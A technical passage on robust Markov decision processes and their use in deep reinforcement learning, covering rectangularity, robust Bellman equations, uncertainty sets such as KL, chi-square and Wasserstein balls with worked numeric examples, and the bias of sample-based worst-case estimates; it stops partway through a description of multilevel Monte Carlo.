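# Scaling robust Markov decision process methods to deep reinforcement learning

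## The worst-case objective and why neural networks make it hard

A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) models sequential decision-making when the probabilities of each action's outcomes are known only to lie in a given set. The aim is to find the strategy with the highest worst-case expected reward over that set. Operations researchers developed an exact theory for problems small enough to fit in a table with one entry per situation. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error, usually on problems with far more situations than a table can hold. Training such a network for the worst case requires replacing most of the exact steps with approximations, so the theory's guarantees no longer hold automatically.

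### Markov decision processes

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and transition dynamics. At each step, an agent observes the state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. This probability depends only on the current state and action. The function $P$ is also called the transition kernel or, for short, the model. One run of the process is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory.

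A policy $\pi$ gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, not on the history or the time step. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1, and the return is the sum of these weighted rewards. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under a policy. The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy afterwards. An agent acts greedily when it picks the action with the highest $Q$. Reinforcement learning methods find a good policy from observed transitions, without an explicit $P$. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, the value function, or both, and a network that represents the value function is called the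 critic.

### The robust objective

An engineer who trains a walking robot in a simulator will have some of the physics wrong, friction for instance, and the policy that is best in the simulator may do badly on a real floor. A robust MDP replaces the single model $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ and asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; R(\pi, P),$$

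where $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$. The set usually contains all dynamics within some distance, the radius, of a nominal model $P_0$, which is the model that generates the training data. It is common to picture the minimisation as the move of an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the dynamics.

Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that if the uncertainty set is a statistical confidence region containing the true dynamics with probability 95%, the optimal robust policy has at least a 95% chance of earning at least its computed worst-case return on the true dynamics.

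Satia and Lave studied MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities as early as 1973. The modern theory dates from two 2005 articles, one by Iyengar and the other, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Iyengar's earlier technical report, *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with showing that sets built from confidence regions keep the amount of computation small. Iyengar emphasized rectangularity, a structural condition without which the standard solution method computes the wrong quantity.

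### One model per episode or one per step

A two-step task shows the effect of the condition. After each step the agent lands in either a good state, with reward 1, or a bad state, with reward 0. Its actions don't affect which state it reaches, and rewards are not discounted. Model 1 gives rewards of 0 and then 1, while model 2 gives 1 and then 0. If the same model holds for the whole episode, the return is 1 under either model, so the worst-case return is also 1. If the adversary can choose a model at each step, it uses model 1 for the first step and model 2 for the second, and the worst-case return is 0.

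If the agent can refuse the task at the outset and take a guaranteed 0.6 instead, the difference changes its decision. The agent accepts the task if it expects one model per episode and refuses if it expects the worst model at every step.

An uncertainty set is rectangular when the worst dynamics can be chosen independently at each state (s-rectangular) or at each state-action pair ((s,a)-rectangular). Grand-Clément gives a practical test for s-rectangularity. A set passes if, for any two models in it, using the first in some states and the second in the others always produces a model that is also in the set. The set {model 1, model 2} fails because one of its mixtures gives a reward of 0 twice, which neither model does. Adding probabilistic blends of the two models does not fix this, because a blend that follows model 1 with probability $q$ and model 2 otherwise still has an expected reward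 of 1, so the zero-reward mixture is still missing.

Whether the extra pessimism is sensible depends on the application. Iyengar's counterexample is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. After a ball is drawn, the decision-maker learns at the next step whether it is green, and at the step after that what colour it is. A rectangular model lets the adversary use one proportion for the first announcement and another for the second. If the proportion can be anything, the implied chance of red ranges from 1/9 to 1, although exactly a third of the balls are red. Iyengar thought the assumption reasonable for routing in a road network, where conditions may have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction. He thought it less reasonable for a data network, where traffic passes the same node many times before anything changes.

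On a set that is already rectangular, much of this difficulty goes away for stationary policies. Iyengar proved that such a policy has the same worst-case return whether the adversary must fix the dynamics in advance or may change them at every visit to a state. This equivalence can fail for policies with memory. Grand-Clément describes a process in which one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, and the agent does not know which. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best stationary policy chooses by coin toss at every visit and has a worst-case return of about 2.37. A policy that tosses the coin once, observes the resulting state and from then on repeats whichever action works gets about 4.29. This advantage requires the model to stay fixed, because what the agent learned on the first visit is useless against an adversary who chooses again at every visit. A recurrent network,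 which carries information forward from earlier steps, therefore gains from its memory in this process only if training holds each model fixed through the episode.

Published methods differ in which of these problems they optimise, often without saying so.

### The robust Bellman equation

Rectangularity makes it possible to compute the worst case one step at a time. For an (s,a)-rectangular set, write $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ for the next-state distributions that the set allows after action $a$ in state $s$. The robust Bellman operator $T$ takes a value function $V$ and returns

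$$(TV)(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big].$$

The bracket is the worst-case backup of the pair $(s,a)$. An ordinary Bellman operator uses the expectation under the one known model instead of this minimum. The robust Bellman equation is $V = TV$, and its solution $V^*$ is the best attainable worst-case value.

Applying $T$ over and over finds this solution, because $T$ is a contraction: it brings any two value functions closer together by the factor $\gamma$. To see why, let $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$ in any state. Under every distribution $p$, the expectation of $V$ is then at most the expectation of $W$ plus $d$. Taking the minimum over $p$ on both sides preserves this inequality, and so does the maximum over actions after multiplication by $\gamma$. Exchanging $V$ and $W$ gives the other direction, so that

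$$\|TV - TW\|_\infty \le \gamma \, \|V - W\|_\infty,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$, the maximum norm, is the largest absolute entry. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 132 applications reduce the initial error a millionfold. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes 1,375.

As Grand-Clément points out, this proof does not use rectangularity. The condition is needed to interpret the fixed point as a worst-case value. In the two-step task, the recursion takes the lower payoff at the last step and then at the first, both 0, and converges to 0 even when the stated set contains only models 1 and 2 and the true worst case is 1. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes the stronger claim that contractive robust operators do not exist for non-rectangular sets, which is right only if the fixed point must be the robust value. In practice, robust value iteration can converge and still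 have solved a harsher problem than the one its user specified.

The kind of rectangularity also affects which policies can be optimal. Under an (s,a)-rectangular set, some deterministic policy is optimal, so acting greedily on $Q$ is enough. Under an s-rectangular set, the adversary must commit to one choice for all actions in a state, and the agent may gain by randomising. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and $\gamma = 1/2$, the optimal policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, about 0.73, which a network that outputs only the highest-valued action cannot represent.

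Without any restriction on the uncertainty set, the problem is computationally intractable, even for evaluating one fixed policy. A proof in Grand-Clément's notes turns the vertices of a graph into states, with a reward of 1 in the starting state and 0 elsewhere. The uncertainty set allows moves along the edges and requires that, for each state, the probabilities of entering it from all states sum to one, so the transition probabilities can't be chosen independently for each state. The worst-case dynamics revisit the starting state as rarely as possible, and they reach the theoretical minimum return only if the graph has a tour that visits every vertex exactly once. Deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general algorithm is known and most computer scientists expect none.

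One exception is r-rectangular sets, in which all transition distributions are built from a few shared factors and each factor can take its worst-case value independently. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) gives an efficient algorithm for them. They are less of an alternative to rectangular sets than they seem, because *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) finds that whenever a fixed-point equation of this type solves a non-rectangular problem, some rectangular set gives the same answers.

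### Where approximation enters

Exact robust value iteration visits every state in every sweep. Iyengar timed it on random problems with ten actions and $\gamma = 0.9$. At 500 states, it took between 8 and 9 seconds and ordinary value iteration took just under 5, each with about 150 sweeps. At 2,000 states, the robust version took 650 seconds and the ordinary version 136. He called the timings preliminary, and computers have since become much faster, but a robot whose state consists of 17 sensor readings, each rounded to ten levels, has $10^{17}$ states, which is too many to sweep through. Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013) replaced the table with a weighted sum of features and the sweep with sampled trajectories in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, which they believed was the first attempt to scale up robust MDPs.

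A learner without a model has to estimate the worst case from samples. Tamar and colleagues still assumed that the learner knows the uncertainty set at each state it visits, so that it can carry out the minimisation there. Without a model, the learner sees only one next state per transition. If the set only allows reweighting of outcomes in the data, a single outcome leaves nothing to reweight, and the estimated worst case is just the value of that next state. Averaged over many transitions, these estimates give the ordinary, non-robust expectation, so the learner loses robustness without any error message. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) traces the problem for chi-square sets, a popular family, to a square root in the dual formula for the backup. One sample gives an unbiased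 estimate of the quantity under the root but not of the root itself.

The learner approximates the value function with linear features or a neural network. After each backup, it must fit the new values with a function it can represent, and correcting the value of one state shifts the values of others. With linear features, this fitting step is a projection. The exact robust Bellman operator is a contraction, but the projected operator need not be, so repeated updates may diverge.

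The inner minimisation becomes inexact. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) remarks that evaluating the robust operator can be prohibitive in practice even where convergence is fast in theory, and with continuous states the minimum is taken over distributions on infinitely many outcomes. Practical methods approximate the minimum with a few gradient steps, a handful of candidate simulators or a learned adversary. If the search covers only models in the uncertainty set and evaluates them correctly, any model it finds is at least as favourable to the agent as the true worst one, so any error makes the policy look more robust than it is.

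The data come from the nominal model, but the policy must cope with a different one. A log of a robot walking under nominal dynamics may contain only a few dozen near-falls, while dynamics that push the robot towards falling make them common. The worst-case backup depends heavily on the values of these near-fall states. In the setting of Mandal and colleagues, the learner cannot collect more data from them at will, because it has one continuing trajectory and cannot reset the process or request a sample from a chosen state.

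Errors from all these sources accumulate through the recursion. If every backup is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the values end up within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true values, and a greedy policy loses at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that value error. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the value error is $100\,\varepsilon$ and the bound on the policy's loss is $19{,}800\,\varepsilon$. Actual losses are usually far smaller. But the bounds require an $\varepsilon$ that holds in every state, and fitting a network controls only the average error over the states in the data.

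### Two practical routes

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of 17 robust learning algorithms, groups methods by where robustness enters training. Some methods change the learner, for example by replacing the ordinary backup with a worst-case one. Others change only the learner's experience, using randomised simulator parameters, ensembles of models or an adversary that applies disturbances.

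Methods that approximately solve the robust Bellman equation assume an adversary that chooses again at every step, which leaves the agent with 0 in the two-step task. Training that draws one simulator per episode and keeps it to the end corresponds to the version in which the agent gets 1, provided the training maximises the worst return. Plain domain randomisation instead maximises the average return over simulators. Training with an adversary that pushes the robot at every step is closer to the Bellman version, although this adversary can only apply the forces its designer gave it.

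Chen and colleagues benchmarked robust and standard methods over 273 perturbation settings. The robust methods did better on average, but both groups got markedly worse as the perturbations grew. The kind of shift a method is meant to address did not reliably predict where it did well.

The Bellman approach starts with choosing an uncertainty set whose worst case takes little computation to find. It then requires estimating that worst case from sampled transitions, keeping the repeated updates from diverging, building a neural-network critic on those updates, and improving the policy by following the gradient of its worst-case return. Changing the training environments instead requires deciding which simulators to use, how to weight their worst episodes, what an adversary may do to the dynamics, and whether it may also tamper with the agent's observations. Both approaches involve dividing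 limited samples and computing time among these tasks, then measuring the trained agent's true worst-case return.

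## Choosing an uncertainty set whose worst case can be computed

A learner repeats the minimisation inside the worst-case backup for every transition in its data. Let $p$ be the nominal distribution of the next state after some action, let $v(s')$ be the current value of each possible next state, and write the result of the minimisation as

$$\sigma(v) = \min_{q \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} q(s')\,v(s').$$

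The choice of set determines how much work $\sigma(v)$ takes and which changes in the dynamics the policy prepares for.

To compare the sets, suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1 and to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9, so the nominal mean is 9. No state is worth less than 0. Each set lets an adversary lower this mean by shifting probability towards the state worth 0.

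### Contamination and total variation

The R-contamination set contains every mixture $(1-R)\,p + R\,u$, where $u$ can be any distribution over states. The adversary does best by putting the whole share $R$ on the lowest-valued state, so

$$\sigma(v) = (1-R)\,\mathbb{E}_p[v] + R \min_{s'} v(s').$$

With $R = 0.1$, the example gives $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 0 = 8.1$. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021) took the set from robust signal detection. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends this set for systems where random disturbances, attacks or outliers in the data occasionally make a transition go arbitrarily wrong.

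This backup needs no search over a dual variable, and because it is linear in $p$, one observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of it. It does require the minimum of $v$ over all states, which is easy to look up when the values are stored in a table. With a neural network over continuous states, finding the minimum is a separate optimisation problem, unless the designer knows the lowest value in advance, for instance because the task has a failure state with value 0.

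Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A ball of radius $\rho$ lets the adversary take probability $\rho$ from the best outcomes and put it on the worst state anywhere. In the example, a radius of 0.1 raises the bad state's probability to 0.2, and the worst case is $0.8 \times 10 = 8.0$. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, give the dual formula for values between 0 and $B$:

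$$\sigma(v) = \max_{0 \le \tau \le B} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[\min(v,\tau)] - \rho\,\big(\tau - \min_{s'} v(s')\big) \Big\}.$$

The dual variable $\tau$ caps the values, and finding it replaces the search over distributions. In the example, the bracket equals $0.9\tau - 0.1\tau = 0.8\tau$ for $\tau$ up to 10, so it again reaches 8.0 at $\tau = 10$.

Wang and Zou point out that the contamination set with share $R$ lies inside the total variation ball of radius $R$. This makes total variation the more conservative choice, not the less conservative one as they conclude, because a larger set can only lower the worst case. Here it falls from 8.1 to 8.0, since contamination takes probability from the good and bad outcomes in proportion to their likelihood, whereas the total variation adversary takes it only from the good one.

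### Chi-square and Kullback-Leibler balls

These two divergences measure changes relative to the nominal probabilities:

$$\chi^2(q\|p) = \sum_{s'} \frac{(q(s')-p(s'))^2}{p(s')}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_{s'} q(s') \log \frac{q(s')}{p(s')}.$$

Both divergences are infinite if $q$ gives any probability to a state that has zero probability under $p$, so the adversary can only reweight outcomes that are possible under $p$. Mandal and colleagues chose the chi-square ball for this reason. It suits an engineer whose model includes the right actuator failures but may have their frequencies wrong.

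The dual formulas, in Huang and colleagues' form, are

$$\sigma_{\chi^2}(v) = \max_{\tau} \Big\{ \tau - \sqrt{(1+\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\tau - v)_+^2\big]} \Big\}, \qquad \sigma_{\mathrm{KL}}(v) = \max_{\eta \ge 0} \Big\{ -\eta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-v/\eta}\big] - \eta\rho \Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. At $\eta = 0$, the KL expression stands for the lowest value that has positive nominal probability.

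For the chi-square ball, raising the bad state's probability from 0.1 to $0.1 + x$ gives a divergence of $x^2/0.1 + x^2/0.9 = x^2/0.09$. Setting this to 0.1 gives $x = \sqrt{0.009} \approx 0.095$, so the worst case is $10 \times (0.9 - 0.095) \approx 8.05$. The dual gives the same value at $\tau \approx 18.5$, well above 10, the highest value in the problem. Code that restricted $\tau$ to the range of the values, as is correct for total variation, would stop at $\tau = 10$ and return 6.68.

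The dual also needs the positive part, because dropping it amounts to allowing negative probabilities. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a chi-square dual without it, whose unrestricted maximum is the mean minus $\sqrt{\rho \times \text{variance}}$. This happens to be right in the example. But if the state worth 0 had probability 0.9 and the state worth 10 had probability 0.1, a radius of 0.2 would give $1 - \sqrt{1.8} \approx -0.34$, although no state is worth less than 0.

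For the KL ball, the worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-v/\eta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With a radius of 0.05, the bad state's probability rises to about 0.2067, since $0.2067 \log(0.2067/0.1) + 0.7933 \log(0.7933/0.9) \approx 0.150 - 0.100 = 0.05$. The worst case is therefore about 7.93, and the dual attains it at $\eta \approx 11.7$. A KL radius of 0.1 would give 7.43, much lower than the 8.05 from a chi-square radius of 0.1, so radii are not directly comparable across different types of set.

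Every allowed value of the dual variable $\tau$ or $\eta$ gives a lower bound on the true worst case, so stopping the search for the best value early makes the backup too pessimistic, whereas stopping a search over candidate models early makes it too optimistic. The lower bound assumes that the expectation under $p$ is exact and, for total variation, that the minimum of $v$ is also exact.

Each search is over one number, but every state-action pair needs its own search. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a robust agent from a fixed dataset and replaces the separate KL searches with one network that outputs $\eta$ for any pair. On a pendulum task, this took less than 2% of the training time needed when each search was solved separately, with comparable or better robustness.

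### Distances between states

None of these sets depends on how far apart two states are. A robot whose foot lands a millimetre off and a robot that lands on its back are equally different from the nominal outcome. The Wasserstein-1 distance instead measures how far probability must travel, on average, to turn $p$ into $q$. Its dual is

$$\sigma(v) = \max_{0 \le \eta \le B/\rho} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\Big[\min_{y}\big(v(y) + \eta\,\|z-y\|\big)\Big] - \eta\rho \Big\}.$$

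Suppose the example's two states are the only ones. If they lie one unit apart, a radius of 0.1 allows a probability of 0.1 to move between them. The dual objective is $0.9\min(10,\eta) - 0.1\eta$, and its maximum, at $\eta = 10$, gives a worst case of 8.0. If the states lie five units apart, the same radius allows only 0.02 to move, and the worst case is 8.8.

The set suits simulators whose predictions are slightly wrong everywhere, but its backup takes a lot of computation. For each nominal next state and each trial value of $\eta$, the learner must search the whole state space for the minimizing destination $y$, and with a neural-network critic the search is not guaranteed to find it. If $v$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the worst case is at most $L\rho$ below the mean, and this bound takes less computation. The designer also has to decide how many centimetres of position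 error count as much as one radian per second of joint speed, because changing the units changes the set.

Integral probability metrics generalise both total variation and Wasserstein-1. For a class $\mathcal{F}$ of test functions, the distance is

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(p,q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[f] - \mathbb{E}_q[f] \big\}.$$

Functions with values between 0 and 1 give total variation, and functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance give Wasserstein-1. The practical appeal lies in matching $\mathcal{F}$ to the critic. Suppose $v(s) = w^\top \phi(s) + b$ for some features $\phi$, and let $\mathcal{F}$ contain all functions $\xi^\top \phi$ with $\|\xi\| \le 1$. The function $w^\top\phi / \|w\|$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, so no distribution in the ball can change its mean by more than $\rho$, and therefore

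$$\sigma(v) \ge \mathbb{E}_p[v] - \rho\,\|w\|.$$

Equality holds if some distribution in the ball attains the bound. With one feature, equal to 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, $w = 10$ and a radius of 0.1, the bound is $9 - 1 = 8.0$. The backup is an ordinary average minus a penalty on the weights, so computing it requires no search.

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) applies this to neural networks by penalising all parameters except the bias of the last layer. The derivation does not cover neural networks, because their features change during training, so the penalty no longer corresponds to a ball fixed in advance.

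### Ranges of simulator parameters

Engineers often know their uncertainty as a range, such as a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.1. If $P_\omega$ denotes the simulator with parameters $\omega$ and $\Omega$ the allowed range, the backup uses

$$\sigma(v) = \min_{\omega \in \Omega} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_\omega(\cdot \mid s,a)}[v(s')].$$

*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) builds its test problems this way. It uses tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research, and replaces one to three constants in each task with intervals. Every model in such a set describes a machine that could physically exist, whereas a total variation ball includes dynamics in which a walking robot is suddenly upside down.

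There is generally no dual formula, because the expected value can depend on $\omega$ in any way. If the uncertain parameter in the example were the probability of the bad state, between 0.05 and 0.2, the expected value would be linear in it, and checking the two endpoints would give the worst case, 8.0. This shortcut doesn't work for friction and mass. Trying every combination of ten values for each of three parameters takes 1,000 simulator calls for one backup, all from the same state. Practical methods therefore train an adversary to propose parameters.

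A range of parameter values is also not rectangular if the parameter stays fixed through an episode. Minimising separately in every backup enlarges the set to include robots whose friction depends on the state and the action, which adds the same kind of pessimism as in the two-step task.

### What happens with a deterministic simulator

Most physics simulators return the same next state whenever they start from the same state and action. Suppose the action in the example always leads to the state worth 10, and another state is worth 0. Contamination of 0.1 gives $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$. The total variation dual is $\tau - 0.1\tau$, which is 9 at $\tau = 10$. The KL dual becomes $10 - \eta\rho$, which has a maximum of 10 at $\eta = 0$ for any radius. The chi-square dual becomes $\tau - \sqrt{1+\rho}\,(\tau - 10)_+$, which also has a maximum of 10.

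| Set | Radius | Random next state (mean 9) | Deterministic next state (value 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-contamination | 0.1 | 8.10 | 9 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 8.00 | 9 |
| Chi-square | 0.1 | 8.05 | 10 |
| KL | 0.05 | 7.93 | 10 |
| Wasserstein-1, states one unit apart | 0.1 | 8.00 | 9 |
| Integral probability metric, one feature | 0.1 | 8.00 | 9 |

When the nominal model is deterministic, KL and chi-square balls of any finite radius contain only that model, because they only allow reweighting of next states that the model can already reach, and there is only one for each state and action. The exact robust objective is then the same as in ordinary, non-robust reinforcement learning.

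This affects how to read experiments that use KL balls on standard benchmarks. Cui and colleagues tested their agent on tasks including Pendulum and HalfCheetah, which both have deterministic dynamics in their usual versions. Their method draws next states from a generative network fitted to the data, so the samples vary. But the network produces that variation, so an adversary that reweights the samples is not testing the agent on different pendulum lengths. The agent earned 35% more than its non-robust counterpart when the length changed by 20%, but a KL ball around the true simulator can't explain that gain.

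Adding noise to the simulator makes the KL ball non-trivial, but the scale of the noise then matters as much as the radius. If the next state has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, a KL ball of radius $\rho$ includes mean shifts of up to $s\sqrt{2\rho}$. A radius of 0.05 therefore covers a systematic error of about a third of a standard deviation. A Wasserstein ball or a parameter range protects against such an error without added noise.

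Restricting the uncertainty set to outcomes that are possible under the nominal model has a statistical advantage, because the learner needs no value estimates for states that never occur under that model. However, the policy then has no protection against those states. The learner also still needs good value estimates for states it has hardly seen, because chi-square and KL sets can make rare outcomes much more likely. A chi-square radius of 0.1 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-thousand outcome to about 1.1%, and a KL radius of 0.05 can raise it to about 2.3%. *ORVIT* (2025) therefore goes too far in arguing that chi-square and KL sets avoid the trouble that total variation sets run into when states that are rare under the nominal model become critical at deployment.

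### Contamination as a shorter horizon

Contamination and total variation keep some effect on a deterministic simulator, but often the effect is only to make the agent more short-sighted. Insert the contamination formula into the robust Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}_p[V^*] \Big] + \gamma R \min_{s'} V^*(s').$$

The last term is the same number for every state and action, so it cannot change which action is best. Let $U$ be the optimal value function of the ordinary problem with nominal dynamics and discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. Substituting $V^* = U + c$ for a constant $c$ solves the equation if $c\,(1 - \gamma(1-R)) = \gamma R \min V^*$. Since $\min V^* = \min U + c$, this works out as

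$$V^*(s) = U(s) + \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{s'} U(s').$$

Both problems have the same optimal policies. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves the equivalence for costs and suggests that it shows the set has limited applicability. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.1$, the new discount factor is 0.891, which cuts the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ from 100 steps to about 9. An ordinary learning algorithm can solve this robust problem if only its discount factor is changed.

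In a deterministic simulator, the total variation set is the same as the contamination set. A distribution within total variation distance $\rho$ of a single certain outcome must keep at least $1-\rho$ of the probability on that outcome and can put the rest anywhere. On a continuing task in such a simulator, total variation robustness therefore amounts to using a discount factor of $\gamma(1-\rho)$.

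The argument requires the constant to apply to every action, and it can fail when actions decide whether an episode ends. For example, an agent in a single state can stop, which gives a reward of 6 and ends the episode, or continue, which gives a reward of 1 and returns it to the same state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 0.1$, if the adversary can only redirect the agent to states within the episode, it must return the agent to the same state. Continuing forever is then worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so the robust agent continues. An ordinary agent with discount factor 0.81 values continuing forever at $1/(1-0.81) \approx 5.26$, so it stops.

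If the adversary can also end the episode, the minimum is 0 and the equivalence holds again. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) assumes a failure state worth 0 and so obtains the smaller discount factor. The paper adds that constraint thresholds and tests in changed environments should still use the original discount factor, because the smaller one serves only to solve the robust problem.

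The equivalence also fails if the contaminating distribution can reach only nearby states, or if $R$ varies between actions, because the penalty then depends on the agent's actions. Either change makes the set harder to compute with but more informative about the dynamics.

### Setting the radius

Huang and colleagues treat the radius as a modelling choice and do not claim that the ball covers an estimated error. A useful way to set the radius is to start from a change that the policy should withstand and convert it into each set's units. In the running example, protecting against a doubling of the bad outcome's frequency requires a contamination share of 0.111, a total variation radius of 0.1, a chi-square radius of 0.111 or a KL radius of 0.044. The conversion depends on $p$, so a single radius gives different states different amounts of protection.

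The effect of a per-step radius also compounds over time. With a contamination share of 0.1, the chance of getting through 50 steps without an arbitrary jump is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. A policy that is optimal against such dynamics may not pursue any goal that takes 50 steps to reach. *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that if the dynamics are too unpredictable, "there may be little left to be controlled". At a total variation radius of 1, the set contains every possible transition, and all actions have the same worst-case future.

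Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, propose starting with a small KL radius and raising it during training. They use the fact that the dual variable is a price. In the example $\eta \approx 11.7$, and widening the KL ball from 0.05 to 0.06 lowers the worst case by about 0.11, close to $0.01 \times 11.7$. A high price means that more robustness would cost the current policy a lot. If $\epsilon_t$ is the current radius, $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$ the final one and $\bar\eta$ the average dual variable over recent data, the update is

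$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \epsilon_t - \lambda \Big( \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\eta + 2\alpha\,(\epsilon_t - \epsilon_{\text{target}}) \Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a step size and $\alpha$ sets the pull towards the target.

The two terms can balance before the radius reaches its target. The radius then falls short by $\gamma\bar\eta / (2\alpha(1-\gamma))$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\bar\eta = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 10$, the shortfall is about 0.05, as large as the KL radius in the running example. Users of the method should report the radius at which training ended, because the policy was not trained for the larger target set.

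Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1% in return under perturbations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they varied the physics parameters by up to 10%. An agent trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, had a return of 1,083, compared with 529 for a robust version with a fixed, high radius and 1,280 for the curriculum version. With five training runs each, the 95% confidence intervals of the PPO and curriculum agents overlap, so the results are stronger evidence for the warning about large fixed radii than for the curriculum. The returns are also averaged over random perturbations, so they do not measure the worst case over the KL ball.

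Hopper's physics is also deterministic, so the exact dual variable is 0 for every state and action. Its term in the radius update therefore vanishes, and the radius moves to its target on a fixed schedule, regardless of the agent's performance. A network that still outputs a positive $\eta$ subtracts $\eta\epsilon_t$ from the next state's value. This penalty changes the training, but it results from the network's error.

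## Estimating the worst case from sampled transitions

The dual formulas for the worst-case backup contain expectations under the nominal distribution $p$, and a learner without a model can only estimate these from samples. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of one sampled next state is an unbiased estimate of the expected value, so averaging over many updates removes the noise. The double-sampling problem arises in the robust case because the square root in the chi-square backup and the logarithm in the KL backup cause a bias that averaging does not remove.

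### Why more data does not remove the bias

With several next states from the same state-action pair, the learner could estimate the expectation first and then take the root. State-action pairs recur often enough for this in a small table, but almost never in a continuous state space. If the $10^{17}$ states of the robot with 17 sensors were spread evenly, a million transitions would contain about 0.000005 pairs of matching states on average. Real trajectories bunch together, which makes matching states more likely, but the actions must match too. Pooling nearby states doesn't help, because differences between the states then look like randomness in the dynamics, which the adversary can reweight.

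In the running example, the true worst case over a chi-square ball of radius 0.1 is about 8.05. A single next state gives only the ordinary, non-robust target, as *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) also shows. This target is 10 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, so it averages 9, a bias of about 0.95.

Sampling two next states gives a slightly better estimate. The two are the same 82% of the time, which leaves the adversary nothing to reweight. In the other 18%, the estimated probabilities are one half each, the adversary can raise the bad state's share to about 0.658, and the estimate is 3.42. The average estimate is $0.81 \times 10 + 0.18 \times 3.42 \approx 8.72$. It falls to 8.52 with four samples and 8.19 with sixteen, and with a hundred it is within about 0.01 of the true value.

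These plug-in estimates are optimistic on average for any divergence ball of this kind. The worst-case value is convex in $p$, so by Jensen's inequality its average over noisy estimates of $p$ is at least its value at $p$. No fixed number of samples removes the bias completely. With $n$ draws from two possible outcomes, the average of any estimator is a polynomial in the bad outcome's probability, but the chi-square worst case contains a square root of that probability, so the two can't be equal for every probability.

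The gap between 9 and 8.05 combines two errors. With $c = \sqrt{1+\rho}$, the chi-square dual maximises $\tau - c\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[(\tau - v)_+^2]}$ over $\tau$, and the maximum is at $\tau \approx 18.49$. If the learner used this value but took the square root separately for each sample, the target would average 8.54. Choosing a new $\tau$ for each sample raises the average to 9.

### Drawing several next states from a simulator

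Some simulators can be set to any state, which lets the learner run the same action from the same state $n$ times and put the observed frequencies into the dual formula. Each backup requires $n$ simulator calls, and the remaining bias in the example is roughly $1.3/n$ for large $n$.

Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias by making the number of samples random. Liang and colleagues describe the version that Liu and colleagues brought to robust Q-learning in 2022. For each backup, the learner does the following:

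1. Draw a level $N$ with probability $b_N = \beta(1-\beta)^N$, for $N = 0, 1, 2, \dots$
2. Draw $2^{N+1}$ next states from the simulator.
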